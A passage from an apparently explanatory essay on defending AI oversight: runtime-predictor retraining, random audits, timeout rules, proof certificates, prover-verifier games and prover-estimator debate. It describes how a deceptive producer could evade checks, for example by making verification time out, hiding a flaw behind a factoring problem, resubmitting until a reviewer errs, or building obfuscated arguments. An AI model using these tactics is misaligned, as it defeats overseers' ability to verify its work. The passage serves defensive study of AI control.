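Retraining the predictor on the new outputs is the simplest defence. *HardCore Generation* provides some evidence that this can work, although its purpose was to make up for scarce data. The researchers trained SATzilla's runtime models on small sets of circuit formulas, with or without three generated formulas for each original, and tested them on 10,000 other formulas. With 400 originals, adding the generated formulas reduced the average error from 606 to 282 seconds. Across training sets of 100 to 500 originals, the reduction was between 27 and 53 per cent. An overseer could similarly generate hard formulas and train the predictor on them before a producer submits any.

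The choice of generated formulas matters. The researchers found no comparable improvement from the other generators. Li and colleagues used generated formulas to choose CaDiCaL's settings. With its default settings, the solver averaged 62 seconds on the real multiplier formulas. Tuning on formulas from G2SAT, another earlier generator, raised the average to 149 seconds, because G2SAT's formulas were trivial and the settings that suited them were poor for real ones. Tuning on HardSATGEN's formulas reduced it to 53 seconds.

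Retraining also lags behind the producer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model changes its environment, which then supplies the data for the next model. The producer can adapt during each round. A random forest cannot predict a time longer than its longest training run, so it will underestimate the time for outputs that exceed that limit until the training set includes similar ones. Retraining also needs correct labels, which solver runs supply but ordinary reviews often do not.

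In a random audit, the overseer fully checks a random sample of outputs, whatever their forecasts, so a producer cannot be sure of avoiding scrutiny. Suppose a producer that disguises a flawed output gains 1 unit if nobody notices and loses 20 if an audit finds the flaw. If r is the probability of being caught, the disguise is worthwhile on average only when 1 − r exceeds 20r, which means that r is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Auditing 5 per cent of outputs is then enough to deter the producer if audits find every flaw. If they find only half the flaws, the overseer has to audit about 9.5 per cent.

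The calculation assumes that the producer responds to penalties. For an AI system, this means that audit results must affect its training or whether people keep using it. The overseer must also wait until the outputs are submitted to choose which ones to audit, so that the producer cannot know which to leave undisguised. The main limitation is that an audit cannot find a flaw if the full check also fails, so more audits will not help if the producer can make an output so hard that even the most thorough check times out.

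### No approval without an answer

If the overseer refuses every output whose check times out, a producer gains nothing by making checks hard. The producer could still deceive the predictor, but a wrong forecast would only waste the overseer's time. The overseer would also refuse sound outputs whose checks time out. Under this rule, it would have refused fewer than 5 per cent of the circuit comparisons that Biere and colleagues ran. In fields where timeouts are common, the overseer may be unwilling to lose so many sound outputs, and pressure to make exceptions would bring back the incentive to make checks hard.

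The overseer also needs a rule for resubmission. A producer can reorder an SMT query until the solver proves it without doing any harm, because the proof is still valid, but repeated attempts are a problem when a reviewer can be wrong. If a reviewer accepts a particular flawed report 10 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give the report a 41 per cent chance of being accepted at least once.

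The overseer can require the producer to supply a proof instead of searching for one itself. The producer may know why its design works and can search for a proof while it builds the design. The overseer then has little need for a runtime predictor. A checker for LRAT proofs does no search, so the overseer can estimate the checking time from the proof's length and refuse proofs above a set size.

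Requiring a certificate also protects against flaws that no solver can find. Suppose a producer hides a flaw behind a factoring problem, so that the overseer's solver would run for years without finding it. Because the flaw is a solution to the query, no valid proof of unsatisfiability exists for the producer to supply. Gutfreund and colleagues proved that a solver's code can be used to find its failures, but this doesn't weaken the rule because the rule doesn't rely on the overseer's solver.

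But the requirement excludes sound designs for which nobody can find a proof of manageable length. A producer that influences the specification or its encoding might also satisfy the requirement by proving the wrong claim.

### Training for checkable answers

Most AI outputs have no formal specification, so researchers have tried to train models to produce answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small verifier to judge whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

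Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had not taken part in the training, became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. This is direct evidence that training can make a model's outputs easier or harder for people to check, depending on what the training rewards.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right. The training also needed problems with known answers, to determine which solutions to reward. It is not known whether the benefit extends to research mathematics or large programs.

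Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim before a judge, who only has to settle a small part of the argument. In the type most relevant here, one side breaks the claim into smaller claims. A dishonest debater can exploit this by presenting a long argument with one false step. The opponent knows that something is wrong, but neither side can locate the step without an impractical amount of computation. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It is the prose equivalent of a formula whose flaw no solver can find in time.

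*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent does not have to locate the false step. One system, the prover, divides the claim into steps, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each step a probability. The prover then picks a step and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

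Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the estimator cannot identify which. It can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If it treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole argument only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of being correct, even though it has not identified the error.

The example also shows why the method needs further assumptions. At 99.9 per cent per step, the same calculation gives 90 per cent, so a difference too small for anyone to defend reverses the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that arguments are stable, which rules out claims that depend on such tiny differences. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof concerns idealized players. It is uncertain how many real arguments are stable enough, or whether training would produce debaters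 that play this well.
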